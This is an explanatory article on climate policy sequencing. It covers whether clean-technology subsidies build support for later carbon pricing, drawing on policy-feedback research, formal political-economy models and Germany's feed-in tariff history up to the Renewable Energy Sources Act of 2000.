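# Policy sequencing: whether subsidies for clean technology build support for later climate regulation

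## The argument that subsidies can prepare the way for regulation

Policy sequencing means adopting policies in an order in which each one makes a stricter one possible later. In climate policy, it usually means that a government first subsidises clean technology, such as wind turbines and solar panels. The firms, workers and investors who profit from the subsidies then back limits on emissions that the legislature would have rejected at the outset. Political scientists call such a group a constituency for the policy. They developed the argument in the 2010s, partly because California and the European Union, both early leaders in climate policy, had supported clean technology before pricing carbon. Most economists had recommended starting with the carbon price.

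### Why a carbon price is efficient and hard to pass

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a company emits. Its appeal is that companies make the cheapest reductions first, without officials having to know where those are. Suppose one factory can avoid two tonnes at $10 each, while a second would have to spend $80 to avoid one. A rule that orders each factory to cut one tonne costs them $90 in total. Under a charge of $40 a tonne, the first factory cuts both of its tonnes for $20, and the second keeps emitting and pays the charge, so emissions fall by the same two tonnes. The charge also rewards every way of cutting emissions, from better insulation to driving less, while a subsidy for solar panels rewards only solar panels.

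In 1997, 2,500 economists signed a statement in favour of carbon taxes and auctioned emission permits, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* (2019) called a carbon tax "the most cost-effective lever to reduce carbon emissions" and recommended a rate that rises every year until the country meets its emissions goals. Its original signatories included 28 Nobel laureates and four former chairs of the US Federal Reserve. *Leading economists offer 5 carbon tax recommendations*, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, accepts the claim about cost as an economic principle but cautions that the strength of the price signal depends on the details of the tax.

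Governments have been slow to adopt carbon pricing. The World Bank (2026), in *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions*, counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. In 2010, carbon prices applied to only 7% of carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. Governments can also repeal carbon prices. Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, and *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, in the trade publication H2 Bulletin, gives that as the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% that year.

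The usual explanation for this record is that a carbon price has concentrated costs and dispersed benefits. It falls heavily on energy companies and on makers of steel, cement and chemicals, and each of them can work out its bill. The benefit is a less damaged climate, which reaches everyone in small shares, much of it decades later. A company that expects to pay $100 million a year has good reason to hire lobbyists, unlike a household with a small and distant gain. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015), a short paper in *Science* that became the standard statement of the sequencing argument, described costs for "the powerful few" and dispersed benefits for "the weak many". In passages that the environmental news site Grist reproduced, the paper added that even the carbon prices that pass tend to accommodate polluters' demands and so achieve little.

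Meckling and Strecker (2022) list labour and voters, as well as business, among the groups that have stopped carbon prices, sometimes in the legislature and sometimes through the courts. A fuel charge is small for each driver, but drivers pay it every time they fill the tank.

### The instruments

A government can put a price on carbon with a tax or an emissions trading system. A carbon tax fixes the charge per tonne and lets the quantity of emissions adjust. Under emissions trading, which Americans call cap and trade, the government caps emissions by issuing a limited number of permits, which companies trade at a market price. Governments often give some permits free as a concession to incumbents, the established firms whose business the policy threatens.

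Support for renewable electricity comes in more varied designs, and its political effects depend partly on who bears the cost and whether they notice. A feed-in tariff guarantees producers a fixed price, for many years, for each unit of renewable electricity they sell to the grid. The owner of a solar plant can then predict its income from its output alone, which makes banks willing to lend. When the guaranteed price is above the market price, electricity customers often cover the difference through a surcharge on their bills.

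A renewable quota, called a renewable portfolio standard in the United States, requires electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. Although it is a regulation in form, writers on sequencing group it with subsidies because it guarantees renewable companies a market. Suppliers tend to meet a quota with the cheapest renewable source, and Stokes and Breetz (2018) report in *Politics in the U.S. energy transition* that wind supplied 68% of what American state quotas required.

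A tax credit reduces the tax bill of whoever builds or runs a clean plant. The US production tax credit, which Congress created in 1992, paid 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, for the first ten years of a wind farm's output. Taxpayers fund the credit, so its cost doesn't appear on electricity bills. Congress repeatedly let the credit expire and then renewed it, which caused booms and busts in wind construction.

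### How a policy changes later politics

The idea behind sequencing comes from research on policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a review of research mostly on welfare states, Pierson (1993) sorted the ways this happens into two broad kinds.

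One kind of policy feedback works through resources and incentives. A policy that hands out money creates what Pierson called "spoils", and the recipients organise to keep and enlarge them. His example, taken from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, is American Civil War pensions. After Congress first made the pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand more. A policy can also make organising easier. Where governments let trade unions run unemployment insurance funds, as Sweden did, workers had a personal reason to join, and membership rose and stayed high.

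Resources also matter for people who never join a lobby, because those people make commitments that are expensive to undo. American public pensions pay today's retired people out of today's contributions. Switching to private savings would have forced one generation of workers to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own, so Ronald Reagan could not privatise pensions on a large scale. Britain had no mature scheme of this kind, and Margaret Thatcher privatised much of its pension provision. Pierson expected such lock-in wherever a policy leads people to make large investments they cannot easily reverse. A wind farm fits that description because its owner spends most of the money before selling any electricity.

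The other kind of effect is on what people notice and whom they credit or blame. Pierson drew on Douglas Arnold, a scholar of the US Congress, who argued that voters respond to a policy only if they experience an outcome (visibility) and can connect it to a government decision and to the politicians responsible (traceability). Their response weakens as the chain of causes gets longer. For example, a manufacturer knows how an import tariff helps its profits, but a shopper who dislikes a price rarely thinks of trade policy. Politicians therefore prefer policies whose benefits arrive early and are easy to trace, and whose costs arrive late and are hard to trace. By this reasoning, a tax credit hides its cost well but also hides its benefit to the public. With a feed-in tariff, the surcharge may be the only part of the policy that most households see.

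### What makes a policy last, and what turns feedback against it

These effects are far from automatic. Some American reforms fail to build the support that would protect them, and Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, trace much of this failure to the reforms' original design. Benefits can be spread too thinly, as in the Model Cities programme of the 1960s. It was meant to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities, but Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible for the same total sum. No constituency cared much about the programme, and it was absorbed into another funding scheme a few years later. Benefits can also come too late. The Social Security Act of 1935 began collecting payroll tax in 1937 but put off retirement benefits until 1942, and the programme was vulnerable until Congress brought the payments forward and made them more generous.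 Reforms are also at greater risk if they pass narrowly or with only one party's support, or if they leave opponents' institutions in place.

Perceived costs can defeat a policy even when its actual costs are modest. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged the richest beneficiaries up to $800 a year for it. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

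A policy that imposes losses also gives the losers a reason to organise. Pierson's example was US regulation in the early 1970s, which applied across many industries at once. This made executives more aware of what they had in common and helped to create or revive business lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. An economy-wide carbon price also applies across many industries. Patashnik later argued in *Countermobilization*, a book on backlash, that sustained opposition needs motive, means and opportunity. SoRelle (2025) explains in a review of the book that the motive comes most directly from how a policy distributes costs and benefits.

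The political scientist Leah Stokes applied this thinking to American renewable energy laws. *Power politics* (Stokes, 2015) compared six cases of policy change in US states, using more than 100 interviews, and concluded that the relative strength of supporters and opponents best explains which laws states expanded and which they cut back. In her later book, Stokes argues that legislators and lobbyists often cannot tell what a technical energy law will do when it passes, which she calls the "fog of enactment". Once the effects became clear in the first states to adopt quotas, electric utilities and conservative groups organised across state lines and got the quotas repealed or weakened in several of those states.

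Stokes and Breetz found something similar at the federal level. The production tax credit passed with little debate in 1992, while lobbyists fought over fuel economy standards and Arctic oil drilling. Opposition to clean energy grew once the technology was mature enough to take business from incumbents. This complicates sequencing, because as a new industry grows and gains political influence, its rivals have more reason to fight it. However, the two camps are less fixed than this suggests. In its review *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, the Breakthrough Institute objects that some utilities have supported clean energy standards that favour their own low-emission plants, and that groups representing electricity customers have opposed rooftop solar payments that benefit richer homeowners at poorer households' expense.

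### The claim in its 2015 form

Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues drew on feedback theory to recommend that governments begin with "green industrial policy", meaning measures that build up low-carbon industries, chiefly feed-in tariffs and renewable quotas. They argued that a government that starts with a carbon price faces its best-organised opponents when it has few organised allies. Green industrial policy reverses the usual distribution of gains and costs, concentrating the gains among a limited number of firms and investors and spreading the costs thinly over taxpayers or electricity customers. The new industries then have reason to support rules that penalise their polluting competitors. Existing interest groups may shift as well, as a utility might after buying wind farms.

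Their main evidence was that, of 54 jurisdictions that had adopted carbon pricing before 2013, nearly two-thirds already had a feed-in tariff or a renewable quota. The theory predicts this order, but it would also appear if voters who care about the climate demanded both policies and politicians supplied the easier one first. More than a third of the adopters priced carbon without having either policy first. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison with places that never priced carbon, which later statistical studies attempted.

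Kelsey also pointed to the failure of cap-and-trade plans in Australia and in the US Congress, which E&E News reported alongside the suggestion that weak domestic environmental policies were behind it. The American example doesn't fit neatly, because when the federal bill failed in 2010, the production tax credit was already eighteen years old and most states had some form of quota. The example fits only if this support was too small, or too often interrupted, to build a constituency that could win a vote in Congress. But unless "enough" support is defined in advance, almost any failure could be explained away like this.

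Eric Biber, a law professor who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later argued in *Step-by-Step*, a post on the blog Legal Planet, that early subsidies should go to particular sectors, because money spread widely will not produce investments large enough to change what an interest group wants. He reasons that people who have made long-term investments will defend them. He also expects the subsidies to make clean technology cheaper, which lowers the cost of deeper emissions cuts later, and he uses Kelsey's term "green spiral" for the cycle in which a growing industry and more ambitious policy reinforce each other. But he says the government must eventually change its mix of policies, because subsidies cost more as deployment grows, and early subsidies for products such as electric cars go mostly to well-off buyers while taxpayers in general fund them.

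### The economists' objection

Many economists doubt that governments will make that change. The political support a subsidy creates can protect it long after it is needed, and an industry with enough influence to win a carbon price can also keep its subsidies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) accept much of this argument in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*. They judge starting with subsidies politically effective but warn of excess rent capture, where firms collect more than they needed to invest, and of lock-in to technologies that a better-designed policy might not have chosen. Legal Planet's *Carrots are more durable than sticks* (2024) treated the difficulty of repealing subsidies mainly as a strength. The US Congress cut back many clean energy credits the following year.

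A related worry is that subsidies crowd out the carbon price altogether. They let politicians point to action without visibly charging anyone, and they may satisfy the firms that are supposed to demand stricter policy. A solar company whose tariff is fixed for many years earns nothing extra on its existing plants when a carbon price raises the market price of electricity, so it has more reason to lobby for another tariff. Whether new industries lobby for stricter rules or only for continued payments must therefore be established in each case.

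Defenders of industrial policy reply that comparing subsidies with an ideal carbon price is misleading. One of them argues in a 2025 exchange on the IELP Blog, *Is Industrial Policy Undermining the Fight against Climate Change?*, that pricing makes fossil energy more expensive but does not necessarily build the industries to replace it, particularly where several industries must expand together to succeed. Much of the dispute depends on a political judgement about whether a government could pass an adequate carbon price now. If it could, years of subsidies beforehand would be an unnecessary expense. But subsidies look much better, despite their extra cost, when the alternative is continued inaction.

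### What a case has to show

The argument makes a causal claim about particular places, and three things must hold before a place counts in its favour.

The argument requires that a barrier to regulation existed in the first place. A failed bill, or a lobby with the votes to block one, is good evidence of a barrier, but the absence of a carbon price alone is not, because the government may never have wanted one. Later theorists sorted these barriers into four types.

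The earlier policy must have lowered that barrier. Cheaper solar panels or a new renewable energy association are not enough to show that it did, because another country's subsidies may have made the panels cheaper, and the association may lose every vote.

Finally, the argument requires that this led to a stricter policy. A policy's strictness is how much it demands, judged by its targets, its coverage and how well the government enforces it, so a larger subsidy does not count. Researchers usually test this last step with process tracing, which Stokes and Breetz describe as reconstructing what officials decided and when, then using records and interviews to work out why. An election, an oil shock or a court ruling may explain the new law as well as a new lobby does.

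Pierson thought that even a careful history of one place would probably not be enough to show the effect of lock-in, because that requires comparison with a similar case where lock-in did not occur. Patashnik and Zelizer report a complaint by the political scientist Andrea Campbell that feedback researchers had mostly studied cases where feedback appeared. A fair test of sequencing has to include countries and states that subsidized clean technology but never adopted climate regulation.

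## How a subsidy could change what later becomes politically possible

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) names four types of barrier to stricter climate policy: cost, distribution, institutions and free riding. The group of economists and political scientists behind it included Meckling, Kelsey and Biber, who had made the case for sequencing in 2015. They presented the framework again in a journal article, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They accept that a rising carbon price across the whole economy is the best eventual policy, but doubt that a government can simply choose it, so they ask which imperfect policies would make it possible later.

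### The four barriers

The cost of climate policy matters little while targets are modest, but it matters more once a country has used up its cheap ways of cutting emissions. Part of that cost is the price of clean technology, which subsidies can lower by guaranteeing a market in which manufacturers and installers gain experience, as Germany's did for solar panels. The rest depends on the policy's design. Rules that prescribe one technology usually cost more than rules that let companies trade their obligations, so a government can reduce costs by adding trading later and extending the policy to more sectors. It can also end each subsidy once the technology is mature, preferably on a date set in the original law.

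Pahle and colleagues also cite a finding by the economist Lawrence Goulder and his co-authors that weakens the case for starting with a carbon price. At moderate targets, a clean energy standard can cost less than emissions trading because it adds less to the distortions from existing taxes on labour and capital. Carbon pricing becomes the cheaper option as targets tighten.

The costs of a carbon price fall on a few groups while its benefits are spread widely, which is a barrier to adopting one. One response is to build up groups that gain, as the 2015 paper recommended. Another is to win over the sectors that resist most with free permits, exemptions or weaker requirements. These concessions usually make the policy less efficient, and Pahle and colleagues describe a standing conflict between economists, who want to minimise cost, and political scientists, who want to assemble a majority.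 Some concessions are temporary, however. The EU first gave power companies free permits in its carbon market and later made them buy permits at auction.

Institutions can be a barrier when a government lacks the staff, data or legal powers to run a strict policy. The government can start with agencies that already do related work, as California did when it gave climate policy to the board that had regulated its air quality for decades. A political system may also have many veto points, stages at which one actor can stop a proposal. EU taxes need the consent of every member state, which was a decisive reason the EU chose emissions trading over a carbon tax. An early policy can avoid a veto point while support for a stricter one grows.

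Free riding is a barrier because emissions cuts benefit the whole world, while the country that makes them bears the cost and may lose factories to places with weaker rules. Governments can respond with treaties, linked carbon markets, payments to reluctant neighbours, or clubs whose members penalise outsiders. They can also rely on what Pahle and colleagues call "reverse leakage". When one country's subsidies make solar panels cheaper, other countries buy them, and this may change the politics of climate policy there too. Within a federation, companies that face a different rule in each state may ask the national government for a single national rule.

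### Why the next barrier sets the limit

A policy can be only as strict as the tightest barrier allows. Suppose that expensive technology rules out any carbon price above $10 a tonne, that coal companies can block anything above $25, and that fear of losing factories to other countries rules out anything above $40. A subsidy that makes the technology cheap raises the highest feasible price from $10 to $25. Making the technology even cheaper doesn't raise that limit further until someone weakens or wins over the coal companies. Doing that first, while the technology was still expensive, would have left the limit at $10.

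This explains how a subsidy can achieve its own goal without advancing climate policy, and why the order of policies matters. Real barriers, however, are less separate than those in the example. A carbon price might be the best way to address high costs but make free riding worse, because factories would have more reason to leave. Pahle and colleagues therefore define success as progress on at least one barrier without backsliding on the others, though they concede that backsliding is very hard to detect. They also note that the same obstacle often fits more than one category. This flexibility makes the framework useful for planning but hard to test, because almost any history of climate policy can be described as the removal of some barrier. Their two cases, Germany and California, were both leaders in climate policy, so they cannot show how often such a sequence fails.

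### An illustrative calculation

The example above treats each barrier as a separate ceiling. Legislators may instead weigh several pressures together, so that strong support makes up for a high cost. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that a carbon price passes if

B + G > C + L + R

where B is voter support, G is the political weight of clean industry, C is the cost of complying, L is the weight of incumbents, and R is voters' resentment of the surcharge that pays for the subsidy. At the start, a carbon price has 35 points in favour and 60 against. A subsidy then builds up clean industry and halves the compliance cost, at the price of some resentment, and the carbon price passes by 45 to 43.

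| Situation | In favour (B + G) | Against (C + L + R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 30 + 5 = 35 | 40 + 20 + 0 = 60 | Fails |
| After the subsidy | 30 + 15 = 45 | 20 + 20 + 3 = 43 | Passes |
| Stronger industry only | 30 + 15 = 45 | 40 + 20 + 3 = 63 | Fails |
| Cheaper technology only | 30 + 5 = 35 | 20 + 20 + 3 = 43 | Fails |
| Both changes, more resentment | 30 + 15 = 45 | 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 | Fails |
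| Much cheaper technology only | 30 + 5 = 35 | 10 + 20 + 3 = 33 | Passes |

Even if nobody resented the surcharge, neither change would be enough alone. The stronger industry closes 10 points of the initial 25-point gap and the cheaper technology closes 20, so with both changes the carbon price passes only if resentment is below 5 points. If resentment is 10 points, the carbon price fails even though the subsidy has achieved everything its designers hoped for. If the compliance cost falls to 10, however, the carbon price passes even with clean industry no stronger than before. A researcher who saw a subsidy, a new industry and then a carbon price might credit the industry's lobbying, when the fall in cost would have been enough. The calculation is the same whether the country's own subsidy or another country's brought the cost down.

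*Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (2023) presents a similar model. A politician decides how ambitious a climate target to set by weighing citizens against businesses, and supporters of climate policy against opponents within each group. The best strategy depends on which weight is limiting ambition. For a country like Germany, where many citizens care about the climate but face a powerful opposing lobby, the paper recommends converting polluting firms into supporters and suggests carbon pricing as one way to do so. This reverses the usual sequence, because the carbon price helps create business support instead of following it.

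### When subsidised firms oppose the next step

The calculation assumes that a stronger clean industry will support the carbon price, but Pahle and colleagues warn that it may not. They mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies were a significant force against a stricter carbon price that would have replaced their subsidies. They call this kind of outcome "bad lock-in", in which an early policy removes one barrier and becomes another.

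A firm has reason to support a carbon price if

gain from the carbon price > value of its subsidy × chance that the price displaces the subsidy

A carbon price would help a clean energy company by raising its competitors' costs, but the government might treat the price as a reason to end the company's subsidy. Suppose a wind company would gain 4 from the carbon price, receives a subsidy worth 20, and sees a 30% chance of losing the subsidy if the price is adopted. Its expected loss is 6, so it opposes the carbon price. Once the subsidy is worth only 5, the expected loss is 1.5 and the company supports the price. If the gain and the chance of loss stay the same, the company switches sides when the subsidy's value falls below about 13.

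If the new firms do not meet this condition, they will use their influence against the carbon price. In the earlier calculation, the extra 10 points of clean industry would move from G to L, and the carbon price would fail by 35 to 53 even though the technology would be just as cheap. A government therefore wants the subsidy to be generous while the industry is growing and small by the time it proposes the carbon price, but by then the industry will be better at defending the subsidy. The government could instead guarantee existing contracts by law, which brings the chance of displacement close to zero. But a company with a fixed tariff has little to gain from a carbon price, so the guarantee may only stop it from opposing the carbon price without winning its support.

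Pahle and colleagues give other examples of lock-in. Standards that apply only to new power plants are a common compromise, and the exemption for old plants is hard to withdraw. In North America, natural gas replaced coal and reduced emissions, but the owners of new gas plants may resist deeper cuts. Subsidies can also weaken a carbon market directly, because under a fixed cap each subsidised wind farm reduces demand for permits and lowers their price. As a remedy, Pahle and colleagues favour a minimum permit price, which California already had.

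They considered whether a government would do better to skip the imperfect early policies and go straight to a strict one. Pierson had argued in later work that such jumps between paths are rare, and they adopted incremental change as a working hypothesis.

### Governments that expect to lose office

So far, the government has been treated as a planner with plenty of time. But real governments face elections, and several researchers have built formal models of what a government does when its successor may disagree with it.

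Aklin and Urpelainen (2013), in *Political Competition, Path Dependence, and the Strategy of Sustainable Energy Transitions*, model competition between a "green" government, which favours renewable energy, and a "brown" one, which does not. In the model, support for renewables strengthens the groups that later demand more of it. The green government can use this reinforcement to constrain its successor by building a constituency that the successor would have to fight. The brown government anticipates this effect and gives renewables less support than it otherwise would, to keep the constituency from forming. Changes in international energy prices are treated as external shocks. Reinforcement has less effect when these prices are high, plausibly because expensive fuel gives any government a reason to support renewables.

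Governments hostile to climate policy may withhold subsidies on purpose, which is another reason to doubt the evidence from 2015. If they do, the places with subsidies are mostly places where climate-minded parties have governed, and those parties would probably have wanted a carbon price even without the subsidies.

A later government's incentives can also change even if no new group of supporters forms. Dumas, Rising and Urpelainen (2016), in *Political competition and renewable energy transitions over long time horizons*, simulated 50 years of elections between a green and a brown party, using American and global data on energy costs. Each party sets renewable investment while in office, and renewable capacity gets cheaper as its share of the energy supply grows. When the green party is much more committed than its rival, the brown party invests modestly in renewables to avoid a very expensive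 crash programme when the green party returns to power. Those investments lower costs further. The result depends on the brown party being willing to compromise, and Dumas and her co-authors thought the outlook in the United States "much less bright" because opponents of renewables there were ideologically committed too.

A subsidy can also lead a successor government to choose weaker regulation, the opposite of what sequencing is meant to achieve. *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections* (Hagen and Kollenbach, 2025) models two parties, one representing the young, who invest in power plants, and the other representing the old, who own the existing ones. In each period the winner sets a carbon tax and a subsidy for clean investment. If the party of the young expects to lose the next election, it can set a high subsidy so that its successor will not choose a high carbon tax,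 which would leave some fossil plants worthless.

*Feasible Climate Policies in a Democracy with a Climate-Denying Party* (Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt, 2024) simulates one country's economy to compare climate policies that a hostile party cancels whenever it wins. A high carbon tax held warming to 1.8°C if the green party always governed. When a coin toss decided each election, warming reached about 3°C, because companies built fossil plants whenever the tax lapsed. It reached 3.5°C when voters punished governments for unemployment, which the tax had raised to 17.6%, compared with 4.4% without it. However, unemployment fell almost to normal when the government returned the tax revenue to employers as a wage subsidy. The policy mix that elections weakened least combined a future ban on new fossil plants, a tax on heavy industry, and a modest carbon tax that paid for clean plants.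 Electricity companies prepared for the ban by building clean plants, and this made later clean plants cheaper.

### A legislature with a polluting majority

The closest formal counterpart to the sequencing argument is *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition* (2024) by Juan Dodyk, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard. The paper models a legislature whose members care only about their districts' income. Each district has either polluting or clean equipment, and a polluting district can convert at a fixed cost. Clean equipment is more productive in some districts than in others.

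The model has two periods. In each, the government proposes a carbon tax, a subsidy for conversion and an equal payment to every district. The government is either green, meaning it counts climate damage in full, or brown, meaning it ignores that damage. The proposal replaces existing policy if a majority of districts prefer it. The districts then decide how much to produce and whether to convert.

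If most districts are polluting, they will vote down a carbon tax equal to the full damage from emissions. The green government instead proposes a low tax, possibly zero, and a subsidy just large enough to make the median district indifferent between converting and keeping its old equipment with no climate policy. Districts better suited to clean technology gain from the package, so they vote for it and convert. Clean districts are then the majority in the second period, and a green government can pass the full tax. If a brown government has taken over by then, the new majority prevents it from lowering the tax it inherited.

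Both polluting districts and districts that are already clean have to accept the package. Polluting districts want a low carbon tax and a generous subsidy. Clean districts like the tax because they share its revenue, but they will accept the subsidy only if present and future revenue covers it. No package satisfies both groups if clean technology is too unproductive or conversion is too expensive. The plan can also fail when the green government puts a very high value on preventing climate damage. Polluting districts then expect a severe carbon tax later, so the subsidy needed to win their support costs more than the clean districts will accept. Even when a package could pass, the government may find it so wasteful that it prefers to do nothing.

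The risk of losing office can make the first step easier. If districts suspect that a brown government will end the sequence, fewer convert, so the subsidy costs less and the government has more money to win votes. Dodyk finds that this effect can outweigh the damage to investment if enough districts are polluting at the start, and suggests the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 as a plausible example. But the same risk also makes a later government more likely to interrupt the sequence.

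Expectations can also work in the government's favour. If districts are confident that a strict carbon tax is coming, enough of them may convert to give it a majority. This offers a mechanism for an idea about international cooperation in Urpelainen's *A model of dynamic climate governance* (2013). Urpelainen's premise is that present politics rule out an immediate solution to global warming. He proposes a series of feasible "small wins", guided by the "big dream" of a comprehensive climate regime. Governments should choose early measures, in his view, for the technological and political potential they build. In Dodyk's model, a distant goal could help by changing what investors expect, but only if the government is sufficiently concerned about the climate and its opponents are not too strong at the start.

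The main version of Dodyk's model leaves out two of the difficulties described above. Voters don't resent the subsidy's cost as such, and the subsidy is a single payment, so converted districts have no continuing income to protect when the carbon tax is introduced. Dodyk reports the same sequence with feed-in tariffs if clean technology is advanced, capital is cheap and people give enough weight to the future.

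### Consumers, firms and a threshold

*The Political Economics of Green Transitions* (Besley and Persson 2022, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023) adds consumers whose values change. Green consumers prefer goods made without pollution, which cost more to produce, while brown consumers don't care how goods are made. In each period, two parties that want only to win propose taxes or subsidies on both kinds of goods. After the election, firms choose their technology for the next period, and parents pass on whichever values they expect to serve their children better.

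Firms are more likely to go green if they expect many green customers, and green values are more attractive when there are plenty of green goods to buy. The advantage of holding green values therefore rises with the share of people who hold them. Besley and Persson write it, for most of the range, as

advantage = δ₀ + δ₁ × green share

where δ₁ is positive and, without any climate policy, δ₀ is negative. Green values spread when the advantage is above zero. If δ₀ were −0.2 and δ₁ were 0.5, the threshold would be a green share of 40%. A society that started at 45% would turn green without government help, and one that started at 35% would turn steadily browner, even if everyone would be better off with a green economy.

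Taxes on polluting goods lower the threshold and can remove it when the damage is large compared with the extra cost of clean production. But a party can set taxes only for its own term. Firms choose next period's technology based on next period's taxes, which the next winner will set, so a high tax today doesn't influence their choice. This can make a delay in the transition permanent. Suppose everyone knows pollution will become far more harmful in 20 years. Taxes stay low until then, the green share shrinks, and by the time taxes rise, the share may be too small for a transition.

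A grant to firms that adopt clean technology works differently, because it changes what firms do in the next period, whoever wins the election. More green firms make green values more attractive, and since values change gradually, the effect outlasts the grant. The 2022 paper did not determine the best size of the grant, because brown consumers lose when clean goods replace the cheaper polluting ones. Persson's 2024 slides on the published article give a stronger result, that if a transition is worthwhile for society as a whole, governments set the grant at its maximum and the trap disappears.

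Besley and Persson's model supports subsidising clean technology when future governments can undo a tax, but the argument does not depend on the new industry's political influence. They include lobbying, and find that a transition is less likely when polluting firms are better organised than clean ones. However, they assume that a fixed share of firms in each industry lobbies, and the resulting taxes stay the same however large the clean industry grows. The subsidy works through consumers' values and the market for clean goods, rather than through a growing lobby for stricter rules.

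## Germany's feed-in tariff and the industry it created

Germany passed its first feed-in law in 1990 and began charging for the carbon in heating and road fuels in 2021, the order that advocates of policy sequencing recommend. The guaranteed payments built an industry whose allies could defeat the government in parliament, as they did in 1997. It is much less certain that this industry helped bring about the carbon price.

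### A law the utilities underestimated

In the 1980s very large utilities running coal and nuclear plants dominated Germany's electricity supply. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was their chief ally and refused to subsidise any technology that could not yet compete. *The politics and policy of energy system transformation* (Jacobsson and Lauber, 2006) describes how renewable energy gained ground anyway, up to early 2004. Between 1977 and 1989 the federal government funded about 40 projects on small and medium wind turbines, and solar research at 39 firms, 18 universities and 12 institutes. At the end of 1989 Germany had only 20 megawatts of wind power, but it also had some experienced engineers, a few manufacturers and several associations with policy proposals ready.

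The 1986 Chernobyl accident drew attention to those proposals. Within two years, opposition to nuclear power rose from about half the public to more than 70%. Also in 1986, the German Physical Society warned of a climate catastrophe. Parliament set up a commission on the subject, and its government and opposition members worked well together. Members of parliament began to introduce their own bills on renewable energy. The ministry lobbied against the bills but could not persuade all of the governing coalition's deputies.

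The idea for the feed-in law came from outside government. One source was Eurosolar, a campaign group whose members included several dozen MPs. Another was an association of some 3,500 owners of small hydroelectric plants, many of them conservatives with influence in a larger small-business association. All parties supported the law. The utilities opposed it only weakly, because they expected it to cover a few hundred megawatts of hydropower and were busy taking over East Germany's electricity sector. This resembles the "fog of enactment" that Stokes described in American states. The renewable energy industry hardly existed, so it contributed little to this first step.

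### Why the tariff suited small investors

The law required utilities to connect renewable plants to the grid and buy their output. Utilities had to pay wind and solar plants 90% of the average retail electricity price, or about 17 pfennigs (9 euro cents) per kilowatt-hour. Plant owners did not have to negotiate a contract, bid in an auction or obtain complicated permits, and Jacobsson and Lauber consider this simplicity essential to the law's success.

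Under the feed-in tariff, a farmer with one turbine received the same price as a company with fifty. Large firms could not use their bargaining power or their experience in electricity trading to get a better deal. The guaranteed buyer also made it easier for a household or a village cooperative to borrow. The utilities had little to gain, because the law did not pay them for their own renewable plants, and every turbine someone else built took sales from their coal and nuclear stations.

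The payments also gave German turbine makers domestic customers. The makers worked with local suppliers to adapt components to each design, which made it easier for later manufacturers to start up. The association of turbine makers and owners could now talk to politicians about jobs as well as the environment. By the end of 2002, Germany had 12,001 megawatts of wind power, more than a third of the world's total.

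### The attempt to cut the tariff in 1997

Once turbines began to spread, the utilities challenged the law in court and in Brussels. Their complaint was reasonable, because the law put the cost on whichever utility served a windy region. They were also tired of paying for political decisions such as the subsidies for burning German hard coal, which had exceeded €4 billion a year in the early 1990s. The utilities had to pay a third of that directly before passing it on to customers. In 1996 their association told the European Commission that the feed-in law broke the rules on state aid. The Ministry of Economic Affairs then proposed lower rates, with the support of the Commission's competition officials. Investors held back, and the wind market stagnated until 1998.

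In 1997, metalworkers, farmers' groups and church groups joined environmental, solar and wind associations in street protests against the government's proposal to cut the rates. The engineering industry's association, VDMA, held a press conference in support of the protesters. The government lost the committee vote by eight to seven, and parliament kept the existing rates. According to Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic MP and the first president of Eurosolar, as many as 20 members of the governing Christian Democratic parties were ready to vote against the cut in the full chamber. Scheer supported the law, so his count may be too high. A Christian Democrat who was also a wind industry executive told Jacobsson and Lauber's research team: "In this matter we collaborate with both the Greens and the Communists."

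This is good evidence of policy feedback. In 1990 the metalworkers and machine builders had no wind industry to protect, and seven years later they had one because of the law they were defending. But the vote they won only continued a payment and did not require any coal plant to emit less.

### The Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000

Solar power was still too expensive for the 1990 tariff to make much difference. A federal programme that subsidised solar roofs ended in 1993 with about 2,200 installations, and the government offered no substantial successor. Local activists persuaded several dozen cities to have their municipal utilities pay the full cost of solar electricity, and Greenpeace collected several thousand orders for rooftop systems. The manufacturer ASE threatened to move abroad, and built a new factory in Germany only after it was promised another federal programme.

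The 1998 election replaced the conservative-led government with a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. The two parties had agreed on a tax on energy, a programme for 100,000 solar roofs, better terms for renewable electricity and a negotiated end to nuclear power. The new economics minister preferred a quota to a feed-in tariff, so the coalition's MPs wrote their own bill and passed it in March 2000 as the Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG in German).

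The Greens wanted to extend the cities' solar payments to the whole country, while the Social Democrats were more concerned about industrial jobs. Retail electricity prices had fallen after Germany opened its market to competition in 1998. Payments to wind farms had fallen too, because the old tariff was a percentage of the retail price. The MPs feared this would hurt the country's turbine industry, which was by then the second largest in the world.

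The new Act replaced the percentage with fixed amounts, guaranteed for 20 years:

- A wind turbine built in 2000 or 2001 earned 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for at least the first five years, and 6.2 cents later. Turbines on less windy sites kept the higher rate for longer.
- A solar roof earned 50.6 cents. At that rate, a small system producing 2,700 kilowatt-hours a year would bring in €1,366 annually.
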